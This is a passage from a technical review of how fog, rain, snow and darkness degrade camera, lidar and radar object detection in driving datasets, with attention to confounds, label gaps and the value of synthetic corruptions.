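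The night result is more reliable, and it agrees with the result of Yu and colleagues, whose daytime detector lost 23% on BDD100K images taken at other times of day. Both drops are about half as large as those Mahin and colleagues measured on ACDC. The ACDC team selected intense conditions, whereas many of the streets in BDD100K are probably well lit.

### Detectors that search for any object named in words

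The detectors so far can only find the classes they were trained on. An open-vocabulary detector takes the names of the classes as text, so one trained on general images and captions can look for cars in a street scene without special training. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, tested such a detector, GLIP-T, on real BDD100K images grouped by weather tag. They tested it as released and again after training all of it on BDD100K. The scores count a box as correct at 50% overlap:

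| GLIP-T | Partly cloudy | Overcast | Rain | Snow | Fog | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 43.4 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 43.7 | 46.6 | 31.4 |
| Trained on BDD100K | 71.3 | 77.4 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 69.5 | 66.4 |

The paper gives no separate scores for clear weather or night, so readers can't calculate the drop from normal conditions. Partly cloudy images are the closest substitute, because they are dry and almost all from daytime. GLIP-T scored less than 2 points lower in rain than on these images, and no lower in snow, both before and after training. The fog scores probably come from only 13 images.

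The score for all images is lower than the score for any of the five weather tags. The remaining images, most of them tagged clear, must have been harder, unless the team calculated the overall score differently. Darkness may be part of the reason, since most clear images show night scenes. But many rainy images also show night scenes, and GLIP-T did about as well on rainy images as on partly cloudy ones.

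Pathak and colleagues also looked at the numerical features that GLIP-T calculates from each image. Partly cloudy and overcast images formed separate groups, while rain and snow images mixed with the others. Pathak and colleagues interpret a separate group as a sign of stronger visual degradation, but overcast images had the highest score in both rows of the table. The groups may instead separate day from night, since hardly any of the cloudy images show night scenes.

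Training GLIP-T on BDD100K raised its score on that dataset by 35 points, but raised its score on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in bad weather, by only 2, from 33.8 to 36.0. In individual conditions, its DAWN scores fell by 1 point in fog, 4 in rain and almost 5 in sandstorms, and stayed the same in snow. So most of the gain on BDD100K probably came from learning that dataset's classes and its style of images and labels, rather than from learning to handle bad weather.

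### Where the results agree and where they differ

The table compares the three studies that have a normal score. A plus sign marks a gain.

| Study | Normal score from | Adverse scores from | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahin and colleagues | BDD100K | ACDC | +7% to −3% | −19% to −35% | −16% to −24% | −50% to −63% |
| Sakaridis and colleagues | ACDC | ACDC | −16% to −24% | −8% to −14% | +8% to +13% | −44% to −45% |
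| Michaelis and colleagues | BDD100K | BDD100K | not tested | −1% | −15% | −28% |

All three studies found the largest drop at night, as the segmentation studies did. The size of that drop is much less certain. It ranges from 28 to 63%, and the largest drops come from the study that used different datasets for its normal and adverse scores.

Snow degrades detection more than rain in some studies and less in others. On BDD100K, the detector tested by Michaelis and colleagues lost far more performance in snow than in rain. On ACDC, the detectors tested by Sakaridis and colleagues did better in snow than in rain. The milder rain in BDD100K may explain part of this difference.

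Mahin and colleagues found similar drops for rain and snow, but the similarity depends on which classes are counted. If only cars and people are counted, YOLO11m's drop shrinks from 24% to 4% in snow and from 24% to 14% in rain. Most of its drop in snow therefore comes from 173 trucks and 68 buses. In rain it also lost 15 points on people, although that figure is also subject to the uncertainty about where the rain images came from.

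## How do lidar and radar fare in real fog and snow?

Dense fog degrades lidar far more than cameras. In the main experiment on Seeing Through Fog, a lidar detector lost about 60% of its score in dense fog, while a camera detector lost none. Snow lowered scores much less. Radar waves pass through fog almost unhindered, but radar alone is too coarse to find most cars.

### How fog and snow disturb each sensor

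Fog interferes with a lidar's laser pulse in four steps:

1. The pulse meets water droplets within the first few metres. Each droplet scatters a little of the light, some of it straight back towards the sensor. This is backscatter.
2. The backscatter arrives before the reflection from any car, and it can be stronger because it comes from so close. The lidar then records a point in mid-air, where there is no object.
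3. The rest of the pulse travels on and loses light all the way. After it bounces off a car, it has to cross the same fog again.
4. If the car's reflection is now too weak, the lidar records no point on the car. The detector receives false points close to the sensor and a gap where the car should be.

The earlier formula for contrast in fog gives a rough estimate of the loss if the distance is doubled for the return trip:

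remaining light = 0.05^(2d / V)

When visibility is 50 m, a car 25 m away returns about 5% of the lidar light it would return in clear air, and a car 50 m away returns only 0.25%. This fits measurements by Bijelic and colleagues, whose lidars reached 100 m or more in clear air but only about 25 m when visibility was below 50 m.

The raw lidar signal may still contain reflections from some of the cars lost in fog. A standard lidar reduces the returning light to one or two peaks, such as the strongest and the last. *Fog-FWL* (2026) presents 7,527 real foggy frames that record the full returning signal over time, and finds that standard peak detection discards most reflections from objects in dense fog. The paper has no detection results yet, so it is unclear how many of those reflections a detector could use.

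Snowflakes are larger and farther apart than fog droplets, so they produce scattered single points. Kurup and Bos found most of these points within 20 m of the sensor, and *LiSnowNet* (Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson, 2022) reports that most of those in CADC and WADS are within 25 m. The number of snow points in a scan of 65,536 ranges from a few dozen to about 10,000, or up to 15%, according to *LIORNet* (Park and Shim, 2026).

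Radar largely avoids the problem because of its wavelength. The radar in Seeing Through Fog works at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. A typical fog droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre across, too small to scatter such waves much. The lidars' infrared light has a wavelength of less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so the same droplets scatter it strongly.

By day, a camera relies on ambient light, so it avoids the early returns that fog causes in lidar. Fog scatters some of an object's light out of the camera's view and adds scattered daylight in its place. Both effects grow with distance, so objects fade gradually with distance and nearby cars stay visible. At a visibility of 50 m, a car 25 m away keeps 22% of its contrast.

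### Detectors trained only on clear frames

Bijelic and colleagues trained one detector for each of four sensors on the clear-weather frames of Seeing Through Fog, then tested them in each type of weather. The detectors shared the same design and training settings, and each predicted all its boxes in a single pass, as YOLO models do. The team projected the lidar and radar data onto the camera image so that the same design would work for every sensor. The lidar detector, for example, received depth, height and reflection strength at each pixel instead of colour.

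The table gives the AP for "easy" cars, which are large in the image and mostly unobstructed. The last four rows are for models that combine sensors.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 85.43 | 87.76 | 87.89 | 84.33 |
| Gated camera | 77.10 | 80.65 | 75.16 | 77.32 |
| Lidar | 73.46 | 68.43 | 28.98 | 67.50 |
| Radar | 10.26 | 16.92 | 16.33 | 12.94 |
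| AVOD (camera and lidar) | 66.47 | 60.40 | 33.95 | 59.55 |
| Frustum PointNet (camera and lidar) | 80.06 | 84.06 | 76.69 | 78.34 |
| Early fusion (all four sensors) | 86.12 | 87.98 | 77.99 | 83.63 |
| Late fusion (all four sensors) | 87.73 | 88.33 | 74.07 | 85.49 |

In dense fog, the lidar detector lost 44.5 points, or 61%. (The paper's text gives the loss as 45.38 points, which doesn't match its table.) In light fog and in snow or rain, it lost 7 to 8%. Light fog may have done so little harm because, by the formula above, a car 50 m away still returns 74% of the light it would in clear air when visibility is 1 km, compared with 5% when visibility is 100 m.

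The camera and radar scores rose in dense fog, mainly because the foggy scenes were simpler. If simpler scenes also helped the lidar detector, fog alone lowered its score by more than 61%.

The radar detector scored only 10 even on clear days, so weather explains little of its low score. A detector can hardly draw accurate boxes from this radar's data, which contained at most 100 targets and no information about height. Because height was missing, the team had to stretch each measurement over the full height of the image.

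The lidar detector wasn't strong either. On clear days it scored 12 points lower than the camera detector, and it used a projected image instead of the 3D points that most lidar detectors use. The size of its drop may not apply to better designs.

### When a second sensor makes detection worse

AVOD, which combines camera and lidar, fell from 66.47 in clear weather to 33.95 in dense fog, where the camera alone scored 87.89. But AVOD was already 19 points behind the camera in clear weather, so the two simple fusion models are better evidence that adding lidar does harm in fog. Both scored slightly higher than the camera alone in clear weather, but 10 and 14 points lower in dense fog.

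Bijelic and colleagues attribute missed cars in fog to learned redundancy. In the clear training frames, a car visible in the camera image nearly always has lidar points on it, so the network learns to rely on both. In dense fog, the camera image still shows the car, but the lidar points are missing or in the wrong place. A network trained without such conflicts may then reject a car that the camera detector would have found.

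AVOD also depends on lidar more directly. In *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions*, Mirza, Buerkle and colleagues (2021) switched off one of its sensors at a time on A*3D, a dataset of day and night drives. By day, AVOD scored 55.0 with both sensors, 56.7 without the camera and 0 without the lidar. They suggest that it fails without lidar because it uses lidar to propose where objects might be, which leaves no proposals to check against the camera images. Frustum PointNet takes its proposals from the camera and lost only 4% in dense fog.

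Bijelic and colleagues' own model gives more weight to sensors whose data have higher entropy, a measure of information. It scored 87.68 in dense fog, level with the camera alone.

Without lidar, a car would lose its best sensor for the dark. On A*3D, the score of Mirza and colleagues' camera detector fell from 68.9 by day to 36.5 at night, while a lidar detector's rose slightly, from 60.4 to 61.6. Rain lowered the camera detector's score more than the lidar detector's. On nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, the camera detector's score fell from 66.8 by day to 60.2 in rain, and the lidar detector's fell from 55.4 to 53.1.

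### 3D detection on Seeing Through Fog

The 2019 experiment tested 2D boxes in the camera image. A planner also needs to know how far away an object is, so later work tests 3D boxes. In *SAMFusion*, Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025) compared their own model, which uses camera, gated camera, lidar and radar, with four models that use only camera and lidar. The training set has 10,046 frames, nearly twice the number of clear frames in the dataset, so it must include fog and snow, and this isn't a source-only evaluation like the 2019 experiment.

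The table gives the 3D AP for objects 50 to 80 m away. The paper has no separate scores for clear weather, so the daytime scores are the nearest comparison.

| Model | Pedestrians: day | Snow | Fog | Cars: day | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 29.8 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 52.3 |
| BEVFusion | 8.9 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 14.0 |
| DeepInteraction | 28.6 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
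| SparseFusion | 16.9 | 19.9 | 17.1 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| SAMFusion | 40.2 | 41.5 | 34.3 | 50.7 | 56.2 | 53.0 |

Fog reduced the detection of distant pedestrians the most. MVXNet lost 44% of its daytime score and DeepInteraction 63%, while SAMFusion, with its two additional sensors, lost 15%.

Palladin and colleagues write that camera-lidar models do significantly worse in bad weather than in clear conditions, but their scores support this for only two of the four models. BEVFusion and SparseFusion detected distant pedestrians about as well in fog as by day, and scored 11 to 12 points higher in fog for pedestrians within 30 m. The daytime scores are a poor baseline because the weather test sets contain fewer road users, which the team says makes them easier.

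The scores for cars hardly changed, partly because annotators excluded cars with fewer than five lidar points from the test. Dense fog removes lidar points, so the cars it hides most may not count as missed. The pedestrian labels don't have this gap, because annotators tried to include every pedestrian. Other lidar tests have the same problem. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), which turns CADC into a tracking test, leaves out frames in which the target has fewer than 10 points.

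The scoring was also lenient, requiring a predicted box to overlap the true box by only 20% for a car and 10% for a pedestrian. A correctly sized box for a 4.5 m car could be 3 m too far forward and still pass. The scores therefore show whether a model detected an object, but not whether it located the object well enough for braking.

Radar was more useful when added to other sensors than on its own. When Palladin and colleagues added it to camera and lidar, the score for distant pedestrians rose from 28.6 to 35.0 in daytime, but only from 20.8 to 21.0 at night. They didn't repeat this comparison in fog or snow, where radar should have its greatest advantage.

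Small test sets limit what anyone can conclude about dense fog. *SSLFusion* (2025) tests a camera-lidar model on 2,998 scenes from all weathers, but only 88 of dense fog. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) uses 442 real fog frames as an additional check on results from synthetic corruptions.

### What CADC can show about snowfall

The first release of CADC has no clear-weather drives, and comparing it with other datasets gives conflicting answers. In *Enhancing Lidar-based Object Detection in Adverse Weather using Offset Sequences in Time*, van Kempen, Stegmaier and colleagues (2024) trained the same lidar detector separately on several datasets. Its mAP50 was higher on CADC (64.1) than on nuScenes (51.0), which is mostly clear. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that snow improves detection.

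*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion, but weather is probably not the only difference that matters in its results. Detectors trained on KITTI, a clear-weather dataset from Germany, scored between 7 and 18 on cars in CADC, depending on the measure, while detectors trained on CADC scored between 48 and 57. Training on both datasets gave scores of 33 to 46, lower than training on CADC alone. The datasets also differ in their streets and cars, and KITTI's lidar has 64 beams while CADC's has 32.

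Comparing drives within CADC keeps the lidar the same. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) made this comparison with five lidar detectors. It trained them on KITTI, fine-tuned them on half of CADC with the falling snow filtered out, and tested them on the other half with the snow left in. It grouped the test scans by the number of snow points, with about the same number of cars in each group.

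The detectors scored higher in heavier snowfall. Yang and Bos found the same trend when they tested detectors trained only on KITTI on WADS-3D, a version of WADS with boxes around 30,104 cars. In simulations that add only falling snow, scores usually drop steadily as the snow gets heavier. An earlier study of real snow by Sun and colleagues also reported losses, of up to 50% in vehicle detection, but it had merged four datasets recorded with different lidars.

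Falling snow itself did not help. When Yang and Bos removed the snow points from WADS-3D, the scores rose by 6.7% on average, but the upward trend remained. On CADC, removing the snow made almost no difference. Yang and Bos attribute this to CADC's lighter snowfall. Its scans contain at most 4,447 snow points, compared with up to 19,386 in WADS-3D. The fine-tuning on CADC may also have made those detectors less sensitive to snow.

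The number of lidar points on each car rose with snowfall, with a Pearson correlation of 0.73 in CADC and 0.82 in WADS-3D. Cars with more points are easier to find. Yang and Bos think snow lying on the cars causes the increase. Clean paint acts partly like a mirror and can reflect a pulse away from the sensor, whereas snow scatters it in all directions. Snow also makes a car slightly bigger. In a separate controlled study, they compared clean and snow-covered vehicles and found both effects.

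This explanation is plausible, but cars may also have been closer to the sensor in the snowier scans. For WADS-3D, Yang and Bos found no significant link between snowfall and distance, but the test was weak. The reported significance levels imply that it compared only about ten groups of scans. For CADC, they report how snowfall correlates with the number and brightness of points, but not with distance. The heaviest snow in CADC could easily coincide with narrow streets full of parked cars. If they divided CADC by scan instead of by drive, many of the parked cars in the test half would also have been in the training half.

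CADC can therefore show how a detector's score varies between light and extreme snowfall on those particular drives, but not how much worse the detector does than on a clear day, or whether the snow caused the variation. The upward trend applies only to cars, and Yang and Bos don't know whether snow has the same effect on smaller targets such as pedestrians.

CADC+, a later extension introduced in *How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025), fills much of this gap by pairing CADC's snowy drives with clear-weather ones. The 74 pairs were recorded in the same season with the same vehicle on similar roads. *CADC++*, the thesis behind the extension, reports that objects are distributed similarly in the snowy and clear drives, so a drop in performance between them is much more likely to come from snow. According to Yang and Bos, the first tests on CADC+ showed that snow adds noise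 that training cannot remove and also makes scenes unfamiliar, which training on snow can correct. The clear drives date from around the same days as the snowy ones, so some may still show snow on the ground or on parked cars. If so, the pairs would measure the effect of falling snow better than the full difference between a snowy day and normal conditions.

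## Why can a model score higher in fog than in clear weather?

Fog removes contrast from an image and adds nothing that would help a detector trained on clear days. Yet in the tests by Mahin and colleagues, Faster R-CNN scored 60.0 in fog and 55.9 in clear weather, and the camera detector of Bijelic and colleagues scored 87.9 in dense fog and 85.4 in clear weather. This is probably because the foggy images also differed from the clear ones in other ways. A condition split sorts images by weather, but traffic, streets and distances to other cars change along with the weather, and sometimes the camera and the labels do too. These differences, called confounds, can hide a real loss, as they probably did in both tests, or exaggerate one.

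### Simpler scenes

Bijelic and colleagues attribute the higher scores to simpler scenes. When fewer vehicles are on the road, or drivers keep a longer distance on ice, fewer cars block one another from view, so a detector finds a larger share of them.

Their results by difficulty fit this explanation. They score cars at three levels. The easy level counts only large, mostly unobstructed cars, and the other two also count smaller and more hidden ones. The table gives the change in AP from clear weather to dense fog, in points:

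| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | +2.5 | +2.5 | +7.2 |
| Gated camera | −1.9 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Radar | +6.1 | +5.0 | +4.8 |
| Lidar | −44.5 | −32.1 | −30.1 |

In fog, the camera gained most at the hard level, where hidden cars affect the score most. The gated camera lost 2 points at the easy level and gained 3 to 5 at the other levels, so whether fog seems to harm it depends on which cars the tester counts.

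The radar results give a rough idea of how much simpler the foggy scenes were. Fog hardly affects radar waves, yet the radar detector's score rose almost 60% from clear weather to fog at every level. The camera detector had little room to rise, since it already scored 85 on easy cars in clear weather. But it gained only 2.5 points, so if the scenes were that much simpler, the fog may well have kept its score below what it would have been on the same scenes in clear air.

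The object counts in Mahin and colleagues' study show how different two test sets can be. Dividing them by the number of images gives the following averages (rain is left out because its image count is unreliable):

| Objects per image | Clear (BDD100K) | Fog (ACDC) | Snow (ACDC) | Night (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 11.1 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| People | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Trucks | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
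| Buses | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

A clear image has about two and a half times as many cars as a foggy one, so more of its cars are probably distant or partly hidden. Some of the difference may come from labelling, if the BDD100K annotators boxed small cars that the ACDC annotators left out.

The roads probably differ too. Trucks are 18 times as common in ACDC's fog images as in its night images, and people are less than a third as common, so the fog drives may include more motorway and the night drives more city streets. If so, even comparing fog with night within ACDC partly means comparing two kinds of road.

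### Another country and another camera

Mahin and colleagues took their clear images from American drivers' own cameras and their adverse images from one research team's camera in Switzerland. The detectors were trained on BDD100K, which gave them an advantage on the clear test images and made the measured drop in score look larger. But the clear images were also more crowded, which made the drop look smaller. In fog, these two effects and the effect of the fog itself happened to roughly cancel out for four of the five detectors.

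The camera's position can change even within one dataset. The ACDC team mounted theirs behind the windscreen for fog, rain and snow, but in front of it for night and normal conditions. Reflections and droplets on the glass probably lower the scores in fog, rain and snow a little, but they don't affect the comparison between night and normal conditions. Whether this counts as an effect of weather depends partly on definition. A real car's camera often sits behind glass too, and droplets are part of driving in rain, but reflections from the dashboard also occur on dry days.

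MUSES avoids this problem. Brödermann and colleagues used one set of sensors throughout, and their labelled images cover clear weather, fog, rain and snow, both by day and at night. A tester can therefore compare rain with clear weather separately in daylight and in the dark.

### Objects missing from the labels

Recall is the share of labelled cars that a detector finds, so missing an unlabelled car doesn't lower it. Suppose a street has 100 cars, 60 near and 40 far away. In clear air, annotators label all 100, and a detector finds 55 of the near cars and 15 of the far ones, so its recall is 70%. In fog, it finds 50 near cars and no far ones. If the annotators could see and label only the near cars in the fog, its recall is 50 out of 60, or 83%, even though it found 20 fewer cars. With all 100 cars labelled, its recall in fog would have been 50%.

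Nobody has measured how much leaving hard-to-see objects out of the labels raises detection scores in real fog. The best indication comes from MUSES, where fuller labels changed a segmentation score by 11 points. ACDC's labels are also fuller, but they probably omit distant cars that stayed invisible throughout the video. Palladin and colleagues deliberately left out cars with few lidar points, which has a similar effect.

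### Seventy-nine trucks and buses

The average over classes can distort a drop even when the labels are complete. The mAP50 of YOLO11m, Mahin and colleagues' best detector, fell from 68.2 in clear weather to 31.7 at night, a relative drop of 53.6%. The four classes count equally in that average:

| Class | Objects in the night images | AP points lost | Share of the total drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 18.0 | 12% |
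| Person | 829 | 22.1 | 15% |
| Truck | 22 | 57.7 | 39% |
| Bus | 57 | 48.4 | 33% |

Trucks and buses are fewer than 3% of the objects but account for almost three quarters of the drop. The average score for just cars and people falls 27%, from 73.5 to 53.5.

The same calculation for all five detectors gives the following changes. The first number in each cell is for all four classes and the second for cars and people only:

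| Detector | Fog | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | +1% → −5% | −24% → −4% | −54% → −27% |
| YOLOv8m | 0% → −5% | −23% → −5% | −53% → −28% |
| YOLOv8n | +1% → −5% | −24% → −3% | −58% → −33% |
| Faster R-CNN | +7% → −3% | −16% → −1% | −50% → −30% |
| DETR | −3% → −11% | −24% → −1% | −63% → −39% |

The gains in fog and most of the loss in snow disappear. Faster R-CNN's 7% gain came entirely from trucks and buses. Its score rose by 13 points for trucks and by 7 points for buses, of which there were 23, but fell by almost 5 points for people.

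A car has to detect trucks and buses too, so leaving them out doesn't give the true effect of night. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks at night (23%), compared with 59% of the trucks in clear weather. With so few trucks, the true rate at night could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 43%. The detector probably misses more trucks in the dark, but these images can't show how many more.

The rarity of trucks also lowers their AP, independently of darkness. AP depends on precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, so a class can lose most of its score just by becoming rare. Only 13% of YOLO11m's truck boxes were correct at night, compared with 67% in clear weather. Precision fell because the night images contained very few real trucks, even though the detector produced fewer false truck boxes per image. The published rates imply about 35 false truck boxes in 487 night images,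 or 0.07 per image, compared with 0.18 in clear weather. If trucks had been as common at night as in the clear images, and the detector had still found the same share of them with the same number of false boxes, about 66% of its truck boxes would have been correct.

The size of the test set also matters. With 23 buses, detecting one more raises recall by about 4 points. Most ways of calculating AP replace the precision at each level of recall with the highest precision at that level or any higher one. This smooths out dips in the precision-recall curve, which slightly favours small sets because chance produces more dips in them.

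A gain on 23 buses should alert readers that two test sets aren't comparable, but Mahin and colleagues' formula records every gain as a drop of zero. Their table therefore shows a 0% drop for buses in fog for all five detectors, even though the scores rose by 8 to 25%. For Faster R-CNN, the four published drops average 21.4%, but the average is 19.6% when its gain in fog is included.

### What each control holds constant

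Researchers have used several kinds of comparison to separate weather from everything else:

| Comparison | Held constant | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Splits of one dataset, such as BDD100K | Country, labelling rules | Streets, traffic, time of day, individual cameras |
| Test sets of equal size | Number of images | Number and kind of objects |
| Two sensors on the same frames | Weather, scene, labels | Quality of the two detectors |
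| Same-route pairs, as in ACDC | Streets | Traffic, camera position |
| Fog chamber | Staged scene, density of the fog | Little, but the scenes are few and the fog is artificial |
| Simulator | Everything except the fog | Nothing, but neither the scene nor the fog is real |

Using equal-sized sets, as Michaelis and colleagues did for BDD100K, solves only a small part of the problem, because a large random sample already gives stable results for a common class. Becker and colleagues tested one person detector on three separate sets of 870 to 7,836 photographs from a general collection, applying the same artificial degradations to each set. On a scale from 0 to 1, the curves describing the detector's behaviour differed by 0.009 on average between sets for a given degradation, and by 0.13 between different degradations. Chance is therefore a minor concern for people and cars in sets of this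 size. Systematic differences between splits are more serious, and a larger sample can't remove them.

Testing two sensors on the same frames is a stronger control. Bijelic and colleagues' camera detector scored 2.5 points higher on easy cars in dense fog than in clear weather, while their lidar detector scored 44.5 points lower. Because both were tested on the same scenes with the same labels, simpler scenes can't explain the 47-point difference between these changes.

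Bijelic and colleagues recorded the same scene of a car, cyclists and pedestrians in the fog chamber, first in clear air and then in fog of different densities. They compared the entropy, or amount of information, in each sensor's data. As visibility fell, data from the ordinary camera and the lidar got worse because droplets scattered light back to the sensors and less light arrived from the objects. The gated camera suppressed much of the scattered light, and the radar data barely changed. Fog therefore harms the ordinary camera's images when the scene is fixed, even though the camera's detection score rose in fog on the road. But entropy doesn't measure how many cars a detector would miss.

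ACDC comes closest to a matched test on real roads, comparing detectors on adverse images and on 500 labelled normal-condition images from the same routes. But the detectors trained on Cityscapes scored 8 to 13% higher in snow than in normal conditions, so using the same streets isn't enough to make the two sets of images comparable.

Each of ACDC's 2,000 adverse test images has a normal-condition partner, but only 500 of the normal images in the test set have labels. For a stricter test, a tester could score only the adverse images whose partners are labelled, and only classes and distances that occur about equally often in the adverse and normal images. The tester could also run Mahin and colleagues' detectors on ACDC's 1,003 normal-condition images with public labels, which would replace the American baseline with a Swiss one without new recordings.

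### The case for simulated fog

A simulator can change the fog while keeping the traffic exactly the same. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) argue in *FogDrive* that real recordings can't do this, because real fog comes with its own lighting and traffic, and the recording team can't choose its density. They built their dataset in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It contains 132,996 frames from 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, half by day and half at night. Each frame has four versions, one clear and three with fog that limits visibility to about 165, 100 and 50 m. The vehicles and their bounding boxes are identical in all four.

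The simulated camera fog follows a standard formula:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the brightness of a pixel in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the pixel's brightness in the simulated fog. The share of light that reaches the camera, t, falls with the distance d to the object, and β sets the density of the fog. This is the same law as in the earlier formula for contrast in fog, so the simulated fog hides distant objects first, unlike the fog in Common Corruptions.

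Panwar and colleagues trained a YOLOv8m detector on the clear versions and tested it on 7,188 frames at each density. They also trained separate detectors on each density of fog, and tried programs that remove fog from an image before the clear-trained detector sees it. The scores are mAP50:

| Method | Clear | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear images | 69.2 | 56.1 | 45.9 | 27.2 |
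| Trained on clear images, best fog removal | | 62.7 | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the same density of fog | | 69.3 | 71.6 | 64.7 |

With everything else held constant, the score of the detector trained on clear images fell by 19% in light fog, 34% in moderate fog and 61% in dense fog. Its recall fell from 62% to 25% in the densest fog. These drops support the view that the gains in real fog came from confounds. The labels help to show the loss, because a car completely hidden by fog still has its box and counts as missed.

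These labels also miss some vehicles, because a vehicle gets a box only if the simulated lidar hits it at least five times in clear air. An audit found that the boxes cover 99% of vehicles within 40 m but 88% overall. The gaps are the same in all four versions, so they can't make fog look easier than clear air.

The detector trained on moderate fog scored 71.6 in that fog, 2.4 points higher than the detector trained on clear images scored on the clear versions of the same scenes. Panwar and colleagues suggest that fog can make the task easier for a detector trained on it. The labels stop at 100 m, so at a visibility of 100 m no labelled car is completely lost, while the fog hides much of the distracting background. At a visibility of 50 m, the fog hides the far half of the labelled range and the advantage disappears. This explanation is plausible, but the two detectors were trained separately,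 and differences in training could account for the 2.4 points. The explanation also can't account for the gains in the source-only evaluations, whose detectors had never seen fog in training.

The main objection to simulated fog is that it is only as good as the formula that produces it. Panwar and colleagues say any result from their dataset needs checking against real measurements. Their fog has the same density everywhere in a scene, whereas Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly. The formula gives all the fog the same brightness, so it probably doesn't reproduce the glow around headlights at night. It also doesn't simulate water on the lens. The dataset has no labelled pedestrians or cyclists, so it can't show how fog affects a model's ability to detect them.

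The lidar model may understate the effect of fog. At a visibility of 50 m, the simulated lidar returns points from up to about 36 m. The real lidars of Bijelic and colleagues reached only 25 m, but that was in fog with less than 50 m of visibility, so the comparison isn't exact. The simulator adds no fog to the radar data, because fog should have almost no effect on radar according to physics. That assumption is reasonable, but it means the dataset can't be used to test how well radar works in fog.

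A simulator can therefore show that a particular kind of fog lowers a score, and roughly how the loss grows as the fog gets denser. The 61% loss in simulation is not an estimate of how much the same detector's score would fall on a real road.

### Which published drops hold up

Detectors trained by day do score lower at night, but the loss is smaller than the largest published figures suggest. Mahin and colleagues' drops of 50 to 63% fall to 27 to 39% when only cars and people are counted, and that comparison still involves a change of dataset. Comparisons within one dataset give drops of 23 and 28% on BDD100K and 44 to 45% on ACDC, where rare two-wheelers account for much of the overall drop. The best-supported range for the loss is about a quarter to just under a half.

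The lidar detector's 61% loss in dense fog is the best-supported result for any weather. The foggy scenes were simpler, which should have raised the detector's score, and the camera's score on the same frames rules out harder traffic or poor labels as the cause. The 61% figure applies to one simple detector design.

Camera-based detectors do score lower in fog. All five of Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost 9 to 13% on people, and ACDC's same-route comparison shows a drop of 16 to 24% over eight classes. The size of the loss is uncertain because fog density varies and the labels may omit hidden cars.

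Snow has the least consistent results. The 16 to 24% drops on ACDC come almost entirely from trucks and buses, and the 8 to 13% gains on its matched routes probably come from easier traffic. The 15% drop on BDD100K is better evidence that snow does some harm. BDD100K's clear test images probably included more night scenes than its snowy ones, which would lower the clear score and make the drop look too small.

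The 19 to 35% drops in rain can't be used until someone explains the extra images in the test set. The 8 to 14% drop on ACDC's matched routes is more credible, though it includes the effect of moving the camera behind the windscreen.

The large segmentation losses of 2021 are also real, because harder images can't explain them. HRNet scored 35.3 on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, and 74.8 on the same images after training on both datasets. However, the second network had learned ACDC's camera and Swiss streets as well as its weather, so the comparison doesn't show that weather alone caused the 45-point gap between HRNet's scores on Cityscapes and ACDC. The newest models' drops of 2 to 4 points in rain and snow are too small to attribute to weather.

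## Do synthetic-corruption scores rank models as real weather does?

Synthetic-corruption scores rank models only roughly as real weather does. In the main test, segmentation models that scored higher on synthetic corruptions also tended to score higher in real bad weather. The link was strong for snow and weak for fog and night. It is also unclear how much information the synthetic scores add to the models' ordinary Cityscapes scores.

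The claim that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real weather can mean three different things:

- Same ranking: the models that do best on synthetic images also do best in real weather.
- Same size of drop: a model that loses 10 points in synthetic fog loses about 10 points in real fog.
- Same weak points: a model that misses people in synthetic fog also misses them in real fog.

Most of the published evidence is correlations, which measure only how similarly synthetic and real-weather scores rank the models. If every model's real-weather score fell by 20 points, the correlation with the synthetic scores would stay the same.

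### The test on 26 models

Agnihotri and colleagues took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on the Cityscapes validation images with each of the 15 Common Corruptions applied, and on the real images of ACDC. They applied the corruptions at severity 3 because Michaelis and colleagues had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The appendix lists 26 combinations of architecture and encoder for Cityscapes, from U-Net (2015) to the InternImage models (2023).

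The correlations in the table are theirs. The last two columns follow from them.

| Synthetic score | Real score | Pearson correlation | Variance left unexplained | Chance of picking the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 42% | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 25% | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 54% | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 88% | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 93% | 59% |

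The unexplained variance is 1 − r², where r is the correlation. This is the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line prediction from the synthetic scores misses. The last column estimates how often, for two models picked at random, the one with the higher synthetic score also has the higher real score. It equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Chance would give 50%, so synthetic fog scores are only slightly better than chance for predicting which model copes better with real fog.

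These correlations are uncertain because they come from only 26 models. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.89 for the measured correlation of 0.759, and from about 0 to 0.65 for the measured correlation of 0.349. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they assume the models are unrelated, but eleven use a ResNet encoder and six are different sizes of one model, SegFormer.

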